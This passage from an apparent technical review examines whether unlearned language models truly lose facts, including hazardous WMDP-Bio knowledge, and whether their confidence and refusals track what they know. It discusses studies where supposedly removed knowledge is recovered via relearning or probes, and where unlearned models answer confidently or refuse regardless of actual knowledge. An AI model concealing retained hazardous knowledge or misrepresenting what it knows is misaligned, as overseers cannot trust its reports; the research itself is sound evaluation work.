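After unlearning by NPO with the ordinary retain loss, the model still answered forget-set questions much better than the never-taught model did. But unlearning lowered the probability of the forgotten articles too far, so a test based on the model's loss could distinguish them almost perfectly from articles it had never seen. Before unlearning, the same test had distinguished them because they were unusually probable.

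### Uncertainty and obfuscation

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define success by the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ P(y) × ln P(y)

The sum is over the possible answers y. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. By this definition, unlearning succeeds if the model's entropy on a question about the removed fact is about the same as that of a model trained without the fact.

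Sun and colleagues contrast unlearning with obfuscation, which hides a fact by adding false or irrelevant information. Obfuscation moves probability from the true answer to a limited number of false ones, so the model stays more certain than a model that was never taught the fact would be. Similarly, in *Delete and Retain* (2025), a document classifier that had unlearned one category assigned that category's documents to the next-best one with high confidence. However, a classifier retrained without that category might do the same, because it still has to choose a category.

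Sun and colleagues tested the distinction by removing information about ten people, two at a time, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main example of obfuscation was WHP+, which trains the model on generated passages about unrelated people, with those people's names replaced by the target's. They compared it with their own method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the target, while keeping its original probabilities on questions about other people.

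They then gave each model five-option questions and yes-or-no questions such as whether the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Geneva. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice entropy | "Yes" when the claim was true | "Yes" when the claim was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.3% | 0.18 | 100% | 30% to 48% |
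| WHP+ | 36.7% | 1.10 | 100% | 100% |
| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 78% | 58% to 66% |
| Random choice | 20% | 1.61 | 50% | 50% |

WHP+ made the model agree with every claim about the people it had supposedly forgotten. Its confidence in false answers, measured by P(True), might therefore rise after unlearning. The model also chose the right option nearly twice as often as chance, so some of the original knowledge was still accessible.

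DF-MCQ trains for exactly the outcome that the multiple-choice questions measure, so the yes-or-no questions are a better test. The model's entropy on them was 0.64 to 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69. It answered yes somewhat more often to true claims, but there were only 23 of these, so the gap could easily be chance. DF-MCQ also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about other facts in the same Wikipedia articles from 76.7% to 63.2%, compared with 73.1% under WHP+.

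Sun and colleagues compared these models with random choice and did not train a model that had never been taught the facts. Ignorance doesn't always make every answer equally likely. Someone who has never heard of Wilhelm Wattenbach would still guess from his name that he was born in a German-speaking place, and a model trained without facts about him probably would too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that names can suggest nationalities. If an unlearned model gives every answer exactly the same probability, unlearning could therefore have suppressed reasonable guesses as well.

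### Making the right answer too unlikely

Entropy also ignores which answer has the probability. The table gives made-up numbers for a question with four options.

| Model | Right option | Each wrong option | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 94% | 2% | 0.29 |
| Never taught | 25% | 25% | 1.39 |
| Over-suppressed | 2% | About 33% | 1.17 |

The over-suppressed model's probabilities still reveal the right option, because it gives that option the lowest probability. This is easy to miss because the model has fairly high entropy and almost never answers correctly, as it might if it had forgotten the fact. Even a single answer carries some information, since the option the model picks is very probably wrong. If the four options are equally likely to be right beforehand, one answer supplies about 0.3 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right one, whereas an answer from the never-taught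 model supplies none.

Over-suppression also worsens calibration. The never-taught model gives its answer a probability of 25% and is right 25% of the time. The over-suppressed model gives its most probable answer a probability of 33% but is always wrong, so it is overconfident.

Kaleem tested for over-suppression using models whose contents were known. GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which have 124 million and 596 million parameters, learned the birth cities of 108 invented people. There were 12 possible cities, and the forget set contained 48 of the people. Kaleem compared ordinary unlearned models with three kinds of reference model:

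- Present models had learned all the facts and undergone no unlearning.
- Absent models had trained without the 48 people in the forget set.
- Suppressed models had undergone NPO in their upper layers only, with the lower layers frozen so that they still encoded the facts.

A test can establish that a fact is gone only if it can distinguish models that suppress the fact from models that never learned it. Ordinary questions barely separated the two, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, even when Kaleem reworded them. Probes that predicted the city from the model's internal activity did much better, at 0.81 to 0.91. The speed at which further training restored the forgotten answers also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80.

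When Kaleem applied these tests to models that had undergone NPO or RMU throughout the network, the probes and the relearning test gave different results. Most probe results were close to those for a never-taught model. But the unlearned models relearned the forgotten facts faster than a never-taught model learned them, with an AUROC of 0.82 for RMU and 0.58 to 0.69 for NPO. With 48 people per model, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, so the lower NPO results are weak evidence on their own, although all five NPO runs showed faster relearning. Other teams have also recovered supposedly removed knowledge. Apparently, a fact can disappear from a model's answers, and even become undetectable with a probe, without the model returning to its never-taught state.

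The unlearned models also gave the correct cities much less probability than the never-taught model did. The table shows the differences in log-probability, in nats. The first column covers people none of the models had learned about.

| Model and method | Fall for people never taught | Further fall for forgotten people | Total fall for forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO | 16 to 17 | 8 to 10 | 24 to 27 |
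| Qwen3, NPO | 10 to 15 | 13 to 32 | 23 to 46 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Much of the fall under NPO was general damage, because right answers also became less likely for people the model had never learned about. The fall beyond that was over-suppression of the forgotten facts. Even a 7-nat fall makes an answer about 1,000 times less likely. The NPO formula helps explain the size of the effect. If the model was originally sure of an answer, the push to make it less likely is still about half its initial strength when the answer's probability reaches the level expected of a model that was never taught it.

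These figures compare the same city's probability in two models, so they don't show whether the right city became the least likely of the 12, as in the four-option example. In the suppressed GPT-2 models, the right city was still the most likely for about 15% of the forgotten people.

The never-taught models also spread their probability unevenly across the cities. An even spread over the 12 cities would give the right one a log-probability of −2.5, but the averages were −9.0 for GPT-2 and −11.4 for Qwen3. Fine-tuning on the other people had probably made these models overconfident about unfamiliar people, as happened with the invented biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used. An even spread would therefore have been the wrong target for unlearning in this experiment.

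Yang and Yeung tested 820 unlearned versions of small models from five families. Some versions closely matched a retrained model on the wording used in training but had kept some of the knowledge. On reworded questions, their loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats below the never-taught level. A lower loss means a higher probability, so the right answers were about 17 times more likely than if the models had never been taught the facts. Kaleem cites this work as an independent finding of over-suppression, but the 2.82-nat figure is evidence of the opposite.

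Yang and Yeung did find over-suppression elsewhere. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss far above that of the retrained model. They also screened all 820 versions for leftover knowledge using reworded questions. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a never-taught model.

### Whether lost knowledge looks like ignorance inside the model

An unlearned model may still represent its uncertainty the same way as a model that never knew the answer. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They wanted to train P(IK) probes for models that get nearly every available question right, which leaves few wrong answers to learn from. They used gradient ascent to make a model less certain about easy science questions, and trained a probe to predict when the altered model would be right. They then applied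 the probe to the original model.

On hard questions, these probes were better calibrated than probes trained on the original model's responses to easy questions. So the signs of uncertainty that unlearning created must partly resemble those that appear when the original model doesn't know an answer.

But Hager and colleagues also got better calibration by training probes on models with dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network but doesn't remove any particular fact, so the probes may be detecting disrupted processing rather than a missing fact.

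### Testing what related facts reveal

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, judge forgetting by the model's confidence in related facts as well as in the removed one. They drew on YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, for 200 facts that each model knew. They turned each fact into a question with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and calibrated the model's probabilities for these options on a separate set of true and false claims.

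They calculate entropy from the three calibrated probabilities, this time in bits. If "Yes" has a probability of 90% and the other options have 5% each, the entropy is 0.57. A related fact counts as evidence if the model chooses "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1. Another language model then reads these facts, along with their entropies, and rates from 0 to 5 how confidently someone could infer the removed fact from them. The effectiveness score is the average of

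(rating before unlearning − rating after unlearning) / rating before unlearning

In one example, the removed fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Its entropy rose from 0.25 to 1.13, so the model was no longer sure of it. But the model was still around 90% confident that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the removed fact from these two statements, but only as a plausible guess, because a firm known for its work with a company may not have designed every building the company owns.

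The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It compares the score based on confidence in the removed fact alone with the score based on related facts. The last column shows how often the model's replies about other nearby facts stayed the same.

| Unlearning method | Score, removed fact alone | Score with related facts | Nearby replies unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO on sentences, LoRA | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
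| NPO on questions, LoRA | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss on questions, whole model | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |

Including related facts reduced the score by at least 20% in most of the settings that Wei and colleagues tested. The third method seems the most effective, but it also changed the model's replies to most nearby questions. When Wei and colleagues accepted only related facts that the model had very high confidence in, unlearning looked more successful because the judge had less evidence. Even facts that the model has modest confidence in can therefore help reveal a removed fact.

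In a check on 50 facts, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. The judge sometimes missed longer chains of inference, while the students sometimes overlooked connections in large sets of facts.

This standard is stricter than matching a never-taught model. A model trained on everything except the sentence about who created Brookfield Place would still learn the related facts and might infer the missing one. Under the never-taught standard, an unlearned model that can also infer it has not failed. The stricter standard makes sense for protecting private information, but in a test of confidence, a model that can infer the fact should remain fairly confident that it can answer.

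Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts too. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B on relationships between Harry Potter characters. A model may forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings, for example, but still know that Arthur is the father of both. The paper treats the model's confidence in a chain of supporting facts as its confidence in the fact it is least sure of, so lowering its confidence in one fact can break the chain. The researchers therefore look for the set of facts whose removal breaks every chain they found and loses as little confident knowledge as possible.

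The table shows their results for Gemma with NPO and an ordinary retain loss. The effectiveness score here measures how much the supporting chains weakened, with a maximum of 1.

| Facts removed | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.583 | 84.4% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% |

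The score counts a chain as a complete success if the model gets any fact in it wrong, so a badly damaged model can score very well. When Wang, Niu and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain loss to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, effectiveness reached 1.000. But all of the model's answers about nearby facts changed, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 0.814 to zero.

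## Whether unlearned models say that they do not know

An unlearned model asked about a removed fact can make up an answer or say that it doesn't know. If its confidence follows its knowledge, it should admit ignorance more often than it did before unlearning, but only about what it has lost. Most research on this question counts refusals rather than measuring confidence, so the reason a model refuses matters as much as how often it refuses.

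*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) compares nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and repeats some of the tests on Llama-3-8B. The tests use WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological knowledge that could be misused. One method, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse. Three others (RMU, its variant BLUR, and ME+GD) scramble the model's internal activity or spread out its predictions. The other five, including NPO, build on gradient ascent.

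### Refusing twice

For the main test, Gu, Du and colleagues put about 1,200 open-ended questions to each model, with and without an instruction to refuse if unsure. A program identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I don't know" and words such as "sorry" and "unknown". After each refusal, the researchers asked "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to reply yes or no. They counted either "yes" or another refusal as keeping the first refusal. The table shows the main results for Zephyr, including those for ReVa, their own method.

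| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU removed much of the hazardous knowledge without making the model refuse more often. The true refusal rate may be zero for both RMU and the original model. In a check on 4,000 responses, the program that detects refusals wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that another language model had judged not to be refusals. Both models' measured refusal rates were lower than that.

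The original model also rarely said that it didn't know. It answered 64.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know, it knew about 53% of the answers (0.53 + 0.47 × 0.25 ≈ 0.65) and lacked nearly half, yet it refused less than 2% of the questions. RMU increased the number of answers the model lacked, but the model already tended to answer when it didn't know. The unlearned model's low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that unlearning separated its confidence from its knowledge.

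"I don't know" training produced many refusals, but a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Some of the training responses said that the model couldn't provide information on a dangerous subject, and the program counted those as refusals too. This training attached refusals to a whole subject, unlike *R-Tuning*, which relabels only the questions a model can't answer. When Gu, Du and colleagues applied IDK+AP to Llama-3-8B, the model learned to refuse more often without losing the knowledge. Refusals rose from 5.9% to 15.0%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%.

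The second question, "are you really sure", tests whether a refusal is stable, but it doesn't reliably test whether the refusal was accurate. It puts pressure on the model to change its reply, and a model that does so may still have no answer. The scoring also favours models that tend to answer yes. A model that agreed with everything, as one did after WHP+, would keep all its refusals. The program's rules also count a bare "No." as a refusal, although in reply to this question it would withdraw the refusal. Adding the question "Could you answer it after all?" would help, because a model would then have to answer no to keep its refusal.

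### Choosing "I don't know" from a list

Gu, Du and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. NPO seemed to do very well on this measure, raising the share of "I don't know" answers from 12.1% to 71.0% on Llama-3-8B.

To check whether the models were responding to the option's meaning, the researchers kept it in last place but changed its text to "I like the weather in California." The original Llama chose this sentence 2.4% of the time. The NPO model chose it 71.1% of the time, so it usually chose the last option whatever the text was.

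In a further control, the fifth option appeared in one of the five positions, chosen at random. A model that picks at random would choose this option 20% of the time, whichever of the two texts it contained.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| IDK+AP | 22.36% | 19.61% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 19.71% | 17.88% |
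| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |

The original model chose "I don't know" least often, but it was the only one that clearly distinguished it from the irrelevant sentence. The unlearned models chose each about as often as random guessing would. If this test also used about 1,200 questions, each rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so NPO's gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, the rise from 10% to about 20% would have looked as if the models had become more aware of what they didn't know.

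Gu, Du and colleagues attribute the preference for the last option to gradient ascent, which can make the right answer less likely by raising the probability of unrelated tokens. At the start of a reply, these models put nearly all their probability on a few tokens. Unlearning also caused general damage. On a test of world knowledge, the original Zephyr answered 1,591 questions correctly and the NPO version answered 53. The NPO version also scored zero on following instructions, so its choice of option is weak evidence of its confidence.

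### Steering a model towards refusal

ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, changes the model's internal activity instead of training it on written refusals. Gu, Du and colleagues start with 20 questions that the model can't answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, and prompt it to admit when it doesn't know. They average the model's activity just before it replies across the 20 questions, which gives a vector for each layer. They then train the model on forget-set text with RMU's loss, but use this vector in place of RMU's random direction. A retain loss protects other abilities. The best version of ReVa changes part of layer 18, and training takes about six minutes.

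The resulting model refused 60.86% of the questions the first time and 45.42% both times, while its world-knowledge score stayed at 1,592. In a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, refusals fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

ReVa is useful for stopping an unlearned model from making things up, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence follows the loss of knowledge. The training moves the model's activity towards the refusal state for all forget-set text, whether or not the model ever knew a given fact, so a high refusal rate mainly shows that the training worked.

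ReVa's multiple-choice results also suggest that the model learned a way of replying to open questions. The model's accuracy was 30.6%, near the 25% expected by chance, so it had lost most of the answers. Yet it chose "I don't know" only 7.18% of the time according to one of the paper's tables, or 3.18% according to another. A model that could detect that it lacked an answer should choose this option far more often, although the instruction to respond with a letter may encourage guessing.

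One result could support the opposite view, that a model has to lose the knowledge before it will refuse. When Gu, Du and colleagues applied ReVa without RMU, accuracy stayed above 64% and the model refused only 1.7% to 2.7% of the questions. But ReVa may have failed to establish the refusal state in this model. Most of the model's scores stayed close to the original's, although when asked a multiple-choice question again, it gave the same answer only about 30% of the time, compared with 86.5% before. RMU may also make later training easier by giving all forget-set text a similar, unusual pattern of activity, which ReVa can then link to refusal. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing half of the facts about a subject and checking whether the model refuses only questions about that half.

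Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *LUNAR* that the refusal state need not come from questions the model can't answer. Their method also shifts the model's activity on forget-set questions towards its activity on prompts it refuses. In one version these prompts are questions about made-up things, such as imaginary countries, and in the other they are harmful requests. The researchers scored replies by how similar in meaning they were to a set of suitable refusals. Llama-2-7B scored 0.654 with questions about made-up things and 0.694 with harmful requests. Qwen2-7B also scored higher with harmful requests, but Gemma-7B scored higher with questions about made-up things. The researchers chose which layer to change partly so that replies would mention a lack of information and not harm, so one can't tell from a reply's wording which kind of refusal produced it.

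A system can refuse to answer without any change to the model's knowledge. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) adds a separate classifier that checks each sentence of a reasoning model's chain of thought. When a sentence reveals forget-set information, the system removes it and everything after it, then inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards "I don't know". The system refused every forget-set question with the model's parameters unchanged. Because the model starts to produce the fact before the system intervenes, the final reply is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

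### How often a never-taught model refuses

*Unlearners Can Lie* does not compare its unlearned models with a model that was never taught the hazardous material. If a version of Zephyr trained without that material refused 2% of the WMDP-Bio questions, RMU's 1.36% would be normal and ReVa's 60.86% would be far too high. If it refused 60%, ReVa's rate would be normal and RMU's would be far too low. Retraining Zephyr would be very expensive, but researchers can make this comparison cheaply with invented facts.

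Shen and colleagues compared unlearned models with a never-taught model, using a dataset of contracts between made-up companies. One contract took effect on 06-02-1998. When asked for that date, the never-taught model, which had learned only about the other contracts, answered 05-09-2002. Models unlearned by gradient ascent and NPO also made up dates. On a measure of similarity to a refusal, the never-taught Llama-2-7B scored 0.355, close to gradient ascent (0.353) and NPO (0.352) but well below LUNAR (0.677). With invented authors instead of contracts, the never-taught model scored 0.429 and LUNAR scored 0.608.

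These results show that imitating a retrained model and admitting ignorance are separate goals. Shen and colleagues describe the aim of unlearning as imitating a retrained model that states its inability to answer, but their own retrained model made up an answer. Gradient ascent and NPO responded like that model. LUNAR didn't, but it did better than all three at admitting ignorance.

The never-taught model probably guessed because of its other training. It had learned from many contracts to answer a question about a date with a date, much as the models of Kang and colleagues learned a fallback answer from unfamiliar training questions. Shen and colleagues observe that models are often much better at saying they lack knowledge before this kind of fine-tuning than after it. The right baseline is therefore a model with the same fine-tuning on everything except the removed knowledge, since even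 a small difference in the examples of refusing could change how often it says that it does not know.

A model that was never taught about a subject shouldn't refuse every question about it, because that would underestimate what the model can answer. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that such a model often correctly answered questions about the TOFU authors omitted from its training, including some whose answers seem hard to infer.

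Researchers also need to check whether the model refuses questions about nearby facts that it keeps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". Its test of nearby facts used 400 retained questions, each in ten wordings. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared, but 3.4% of the replies were refusals of some kind and another 0.8% were repeated refusal words. The combined rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions about the Cod Wars. The test questions had been part of the retain training, so the rate could be higher for nearby facts that were not.

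### Refusals without training on refusals

The best evidence that losing an answer can itself lead a model to say that it does not know comes from a method called DF-MCQ. Sun and colleagues used it to train models to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about a person. None of the training targets was a refusal, but when asked open questions about the forgotten people, the models often replied that they had no information.

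| Method | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 88.2% |

The effect was also selective, as Llama's score on questions about other people fell only from 91.2 to 90.3. In one example, it could no longer find information about Wilhelm Wattenbach but still placed his birthplace, Rantzau, in the right German state. We would expect this if the model became less confident about the particular people whose details it had lost.

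However, Sun and colleagues had adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the target person. The refusal rate is therefore partly a result of that tuning, even though no training example contained a refusal. A fairer test would choose the learning rate by multiple-choice entropy alone and then count refusals.

The models also said they did not know of the person at all, which goes further than saying they did not know one fact. DF-MCQ trained them on 300 to 400 questions about each person, which may have made the name itself seem unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues had already found internal signals for recognised names that affect whether a model answers. Researchers could separate familiarity from knowledge by removing one fact about a well-known person and keeping the others. A model that detects the missing fact should refuse only the question about that fact.

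### Separating forgetting from refusal

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both forgetting and refusal and to measure each one. They used image-and-text models they had fine-tuned on photographs and profiles of invented people. Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), trains for three objectives at once.

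FASD removes knowledge by applying NPO only to the words that carry the answer, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood." It teaches refusal using a frozen copy of the model that is told in its prompt that it has no information about the person and mustn't guess. The model being trained writes its own replies and learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities. FASD first removes the forgotten answer's tokens from those probabilities, because the copy may otherwise complete an answer that the model being trained has begun. For questions about other people, FASD takes the targets from a frozen copy that sees the correct answers, to protect what the model should keep.

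Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people. They counted replies of "I don't know", then made the model choose one of four options. They also tested two controls that left the original parameters unchanged. In one, they told the model to reply "I don't know", and in the other, they steered its activity towards refusal.

| Version | Replied "I don't know" | Correct when forced to choose |
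|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 64.2% |
| Told to refuse | 100% | 43.3% |
| Steered towards refusal | 92.5% | 45.8% |
| FASD | 70.0% | 15.8% |

The two controls refused more often than the FASD model but still chose the right option much more often than the 25% expected by chance. The FASD model's score of 15.8% seems to depend on the order of the options, since it scored 27.7% when Chen and colleagues rotated them. But the controls also lost about 20 points of accuracy without losing any knowledge, so pressure to refuse can lower a forced-choice score by itself. This may also explain part of the FASD model's drop.

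In the published figures, the steered model refused almost regardless of whether it could pick the right answer. It refused 50 of the 55 questions that it answered correctly when forced to choose (91%) and 61 of the 65 that it got wrong (94%). The FASD model refused 14 of the 19 questions that it got right (74%) and 70 of the 101 that it got wrong (69%). Its few correct choices may have been lucky guesses, so these figures are weaker evidence about whether its refusals followed its knowledge.

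Chen and colleagues then removed parts of FASD one at a time. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 50 open replies from 0 to 5, with 5 for a suitable refusal and 1 or 2 for an unsupported guess.

| Version of FASD | Correct when forced to choose | Refusal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15.8% | 4.42 |
| Without training to remove knowledge | 50.0% | 4.10 |
| Without training to refuse | 58.3% | 1.09 |

Without the training to remove knowledge, the model refused well but could still choose many of the right answers on multiple-choice questions. A version without the training to refuse gave unsupported guesses, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that suppressing knowledge doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. But that version still chose the right answer to 58.3% of the multiple-choice questions, nearly as many as before unlearning. It had stopped giving the answers to open questions but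 retained most of the knowledge, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond after actually losing it.

### Numerical confidence before and after unlearning

No published study seems to have measured P(IK), or confidence stated as a number, on the same questions before and after unlearning. The closest work, by Wei and colleagues and by Wang, Niu and colleagues, judges unlearning by the probability a model gives to a fact. Wang, Niu and colleagues rescaled these probabilities using 400 true and false claims and tested the result on another 200. Rescaling reduced Qwen3.5-27B's calibration error from 0.144 to 0.062 but hardly changed Gemma4-31B's, which went from 0.077 to 0.075. Unlearning can greatly alter how concentrated a model's probabilities are, as NPO did with Zephyr, so a rescaling that suits the original model may not suit the unlearned one.

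*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) measures the loss on correct answers before and after unlearning, separately for questions Llama-3.2-3B could and could not answer at first. Because the loss measures only the probability of an answer, it doesn't show whether the model would also report knowing less.

The same comparison would work well if researchers asked the original, unlearned and never-taught models whether they know each answer, without asking for the answer itself. If confidence follows knowledge, the unlearned model's probability of "yes" should fall to about the never-taught model's level on the facts it lost, stay low on facts it never knew, and hardly change on nearby facts it kept. The unlearning method shouldn't train the model to refuse, because that would make "no" more likely whether or not the model had forgotten anything.

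## Training confidence to keep up with changed knowledge

If teaching a model new facts leaves its confidence out of date, developers can train the confidence as well. The simplest way is to check which questions the model gets right after it has learned the facts, then fine-tune it to reply yes or no accordingly. Fu and colleagues tried this on the seven models they had trained on trivia. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC, which had fallen from 0.724 to 0.682, rose to 0.824, and the model kept its 7-point gain in accuracy. All seven models ended with a higher AUROC than they had before the trivia training.

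A model can therefore relearn to judge what it knows after an update. But this retraining uses new labels for what the model knows, so the model might learn only which kinds of question it is now good at. If it learned to detect whether it has a particular answer, its judgement should stay accurate after later changes without new labels.

### Three training steps

Fu and colleagues' main method begins with the gentler knowledge update, which they call on-policy supervised fine-tuning. The model writes 32 responses to each question. If one response to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" describes the book as a nineteenth-century novel and then names Charlotte Brontë, the researchers replace only her name, with Jane Austen's. The loss covers only the answer:

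loss = −Σ ln P(answer token | question and preceding text)

Leaving out the surrounding text should disturb the model's other behaviour less. The researchers save copies of the model at several points during this update.

In the second step, they train the judgement on all of these saved versions. They attach the same small set of added parameters for the judgement to each version in turn and keep the version's knowledge fixed. The loss is −ln J when that version answers correctly and −ln(1 − J) when it doesn't, where J is the model's judgement that it knows the answer.

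Suppose an early version of the model answers a question with "Charlotte Brontë" and a later version gives the right answer, "Jane Austen". The correct label is "no" for the early version and "yes" for the later one. A judgement that does not depend on the model's state gives both versions the same J, so its average loss is at least 0.69, which it reaches when J is 0.5. A judgement that gives 0.1 for the early version and 0.9 for the later one has an average loss of 0.11. Training on both versions therefore favours a judgement that responds to the model's state, whereas training on only one version would not.

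However, a judgement could reduce its loss without detecting which answers the model had learned. Accuracy on the 5,000 taught questions rose from 68% to 97% during the update, so most label changes were from no to yes. A judgement could therefore detect how far the update had gone and output yes more often for later versions.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes brief reasoning, replies yes or no, and then either answers or explains why it can't. The reward depends on whether the question is labelled as one the model can answer.

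| Response | Labelled answerable | Labelled unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", then a correct answer | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| "Yes", then a wrong answer | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| "No", then a valid explanation | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| "No", then an invalid explanation | −1.0 | −0.5 |

If the model answers correctly whenever the label is "answerable" and wrongly otherwise, replying yes gives an average reward of 2p − 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that the label is "answerable". Replying no with a valid explanation gives an average of −p + 0.5(1 − p), so yes is the better reply when p is above about 0.45. Small additional rewards and penalties encourage the right format and short reasoning.

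### Results after one update

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 held-out trivia questions.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After the knowledge update | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After training the judgement | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

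The gains are repeatable. AUROC averaged 0.777 over four runs of the second step, and 0.811 over three runs of the third step that all started from the same model. Part of the third step's gain may come from the reasoning that the model now writes before it judges, which could include an attempt at the answer. In a separate test on math problems, the trained judgement's AUROC was 0.60 when the model saw only the question and 0.91 when it also saw its full reasoning.

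An AUROC of 0.809 is no better than what was possible without an update, since the EliCal add-on reached 0.810 on the unmodified model, although it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. EliCal scored only 0.618 after the gentler update, but that comparison is uneven because Fu and colleagues used a version of the add-on with much less training. The full method also did less well on a second dataset, Natural Questions, where AUROC went from 0.629 before training to 0.647 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance.

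The taught questions are a better test of whether the judgement followed the new facts. The model replied yes to 80% of the taught questions and 71% of the held-out ones after the second step, and to 74% and 70% after the third, as calculated from the published error rates. Its accuracy was 27 points higher on the taught questions in both cases, so its judgement reflected only a small part of what it had learned. Even that is uncertain, because the judgement was fitted to labels for the taught questions and the model could have memorised some of them.

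### Three successive updates

Fu and colleagues then split the 5,000 facts into three groups and taught them one after another. They trained one judgement after the first update and left it unchanged, and retrained another after every update. Accuracy on each new group reached at least 93.8%. The table shows the results on the same 1,000 held-out questions.

| | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
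| Accuracy | 65.9% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| AUROC, judgement trained once | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Illusion rate, judgement trained once | 0.455 | 0.688 | 0.752 |
| AUROC, judgement retrained each time | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Illusion rate, judgement retrained each time | 0.455 | 0.202 | 0.195 |

The judgement that was trained only once must depend in some way on the model's current state. Its own parameters and the questions stayed the same, yet after the third update the model replied yes to 75% of the questions it got wrong, up from 46%. Accuracy on these questions had barely changed, so the judgement was not responding to whether the model knew their answers. The shortcut would produce this result, because a judgement that had learned to reply yes more often in later versions of the model would do so even more after each further update, including to questions whose answers the model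 had not learned.

A smaller experiment also fits this explanation. Fu and colleagues applied one trained judgement to successive saved versions of a model from a single update. The judgement's AUROC stayed above 0.80, but omissions were more common in the early versions and illusions became more common in the later ones.

The rise in illusions also makes the loss of discrimination look larger than it was. Fu and colleagues don't give omission rates for the successive updates, but they can be estimated by assuming that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The unchanged judgement's omission rate would have fallen from about 14% to 5%, because it answered "yes" more often to everything, while the retrained judgement's rate would have risen from about 14% to 38%. Retraining preserved discrimination, but the retrained judgement's much lower illusion rate probably came mostly from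 giving more "no" answers.

### Applying an old judgement to a later model

The unchanged judgement had an AUROC of 0.754 after three updates, but Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* why such a score can misleadingly suggest that a judgement still works fairly well. They used versions of Olmo 3 and Marin that the developers had saved during pretraining. They trained early versions to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 9, then applied what those versions had learned to later ones without further training.

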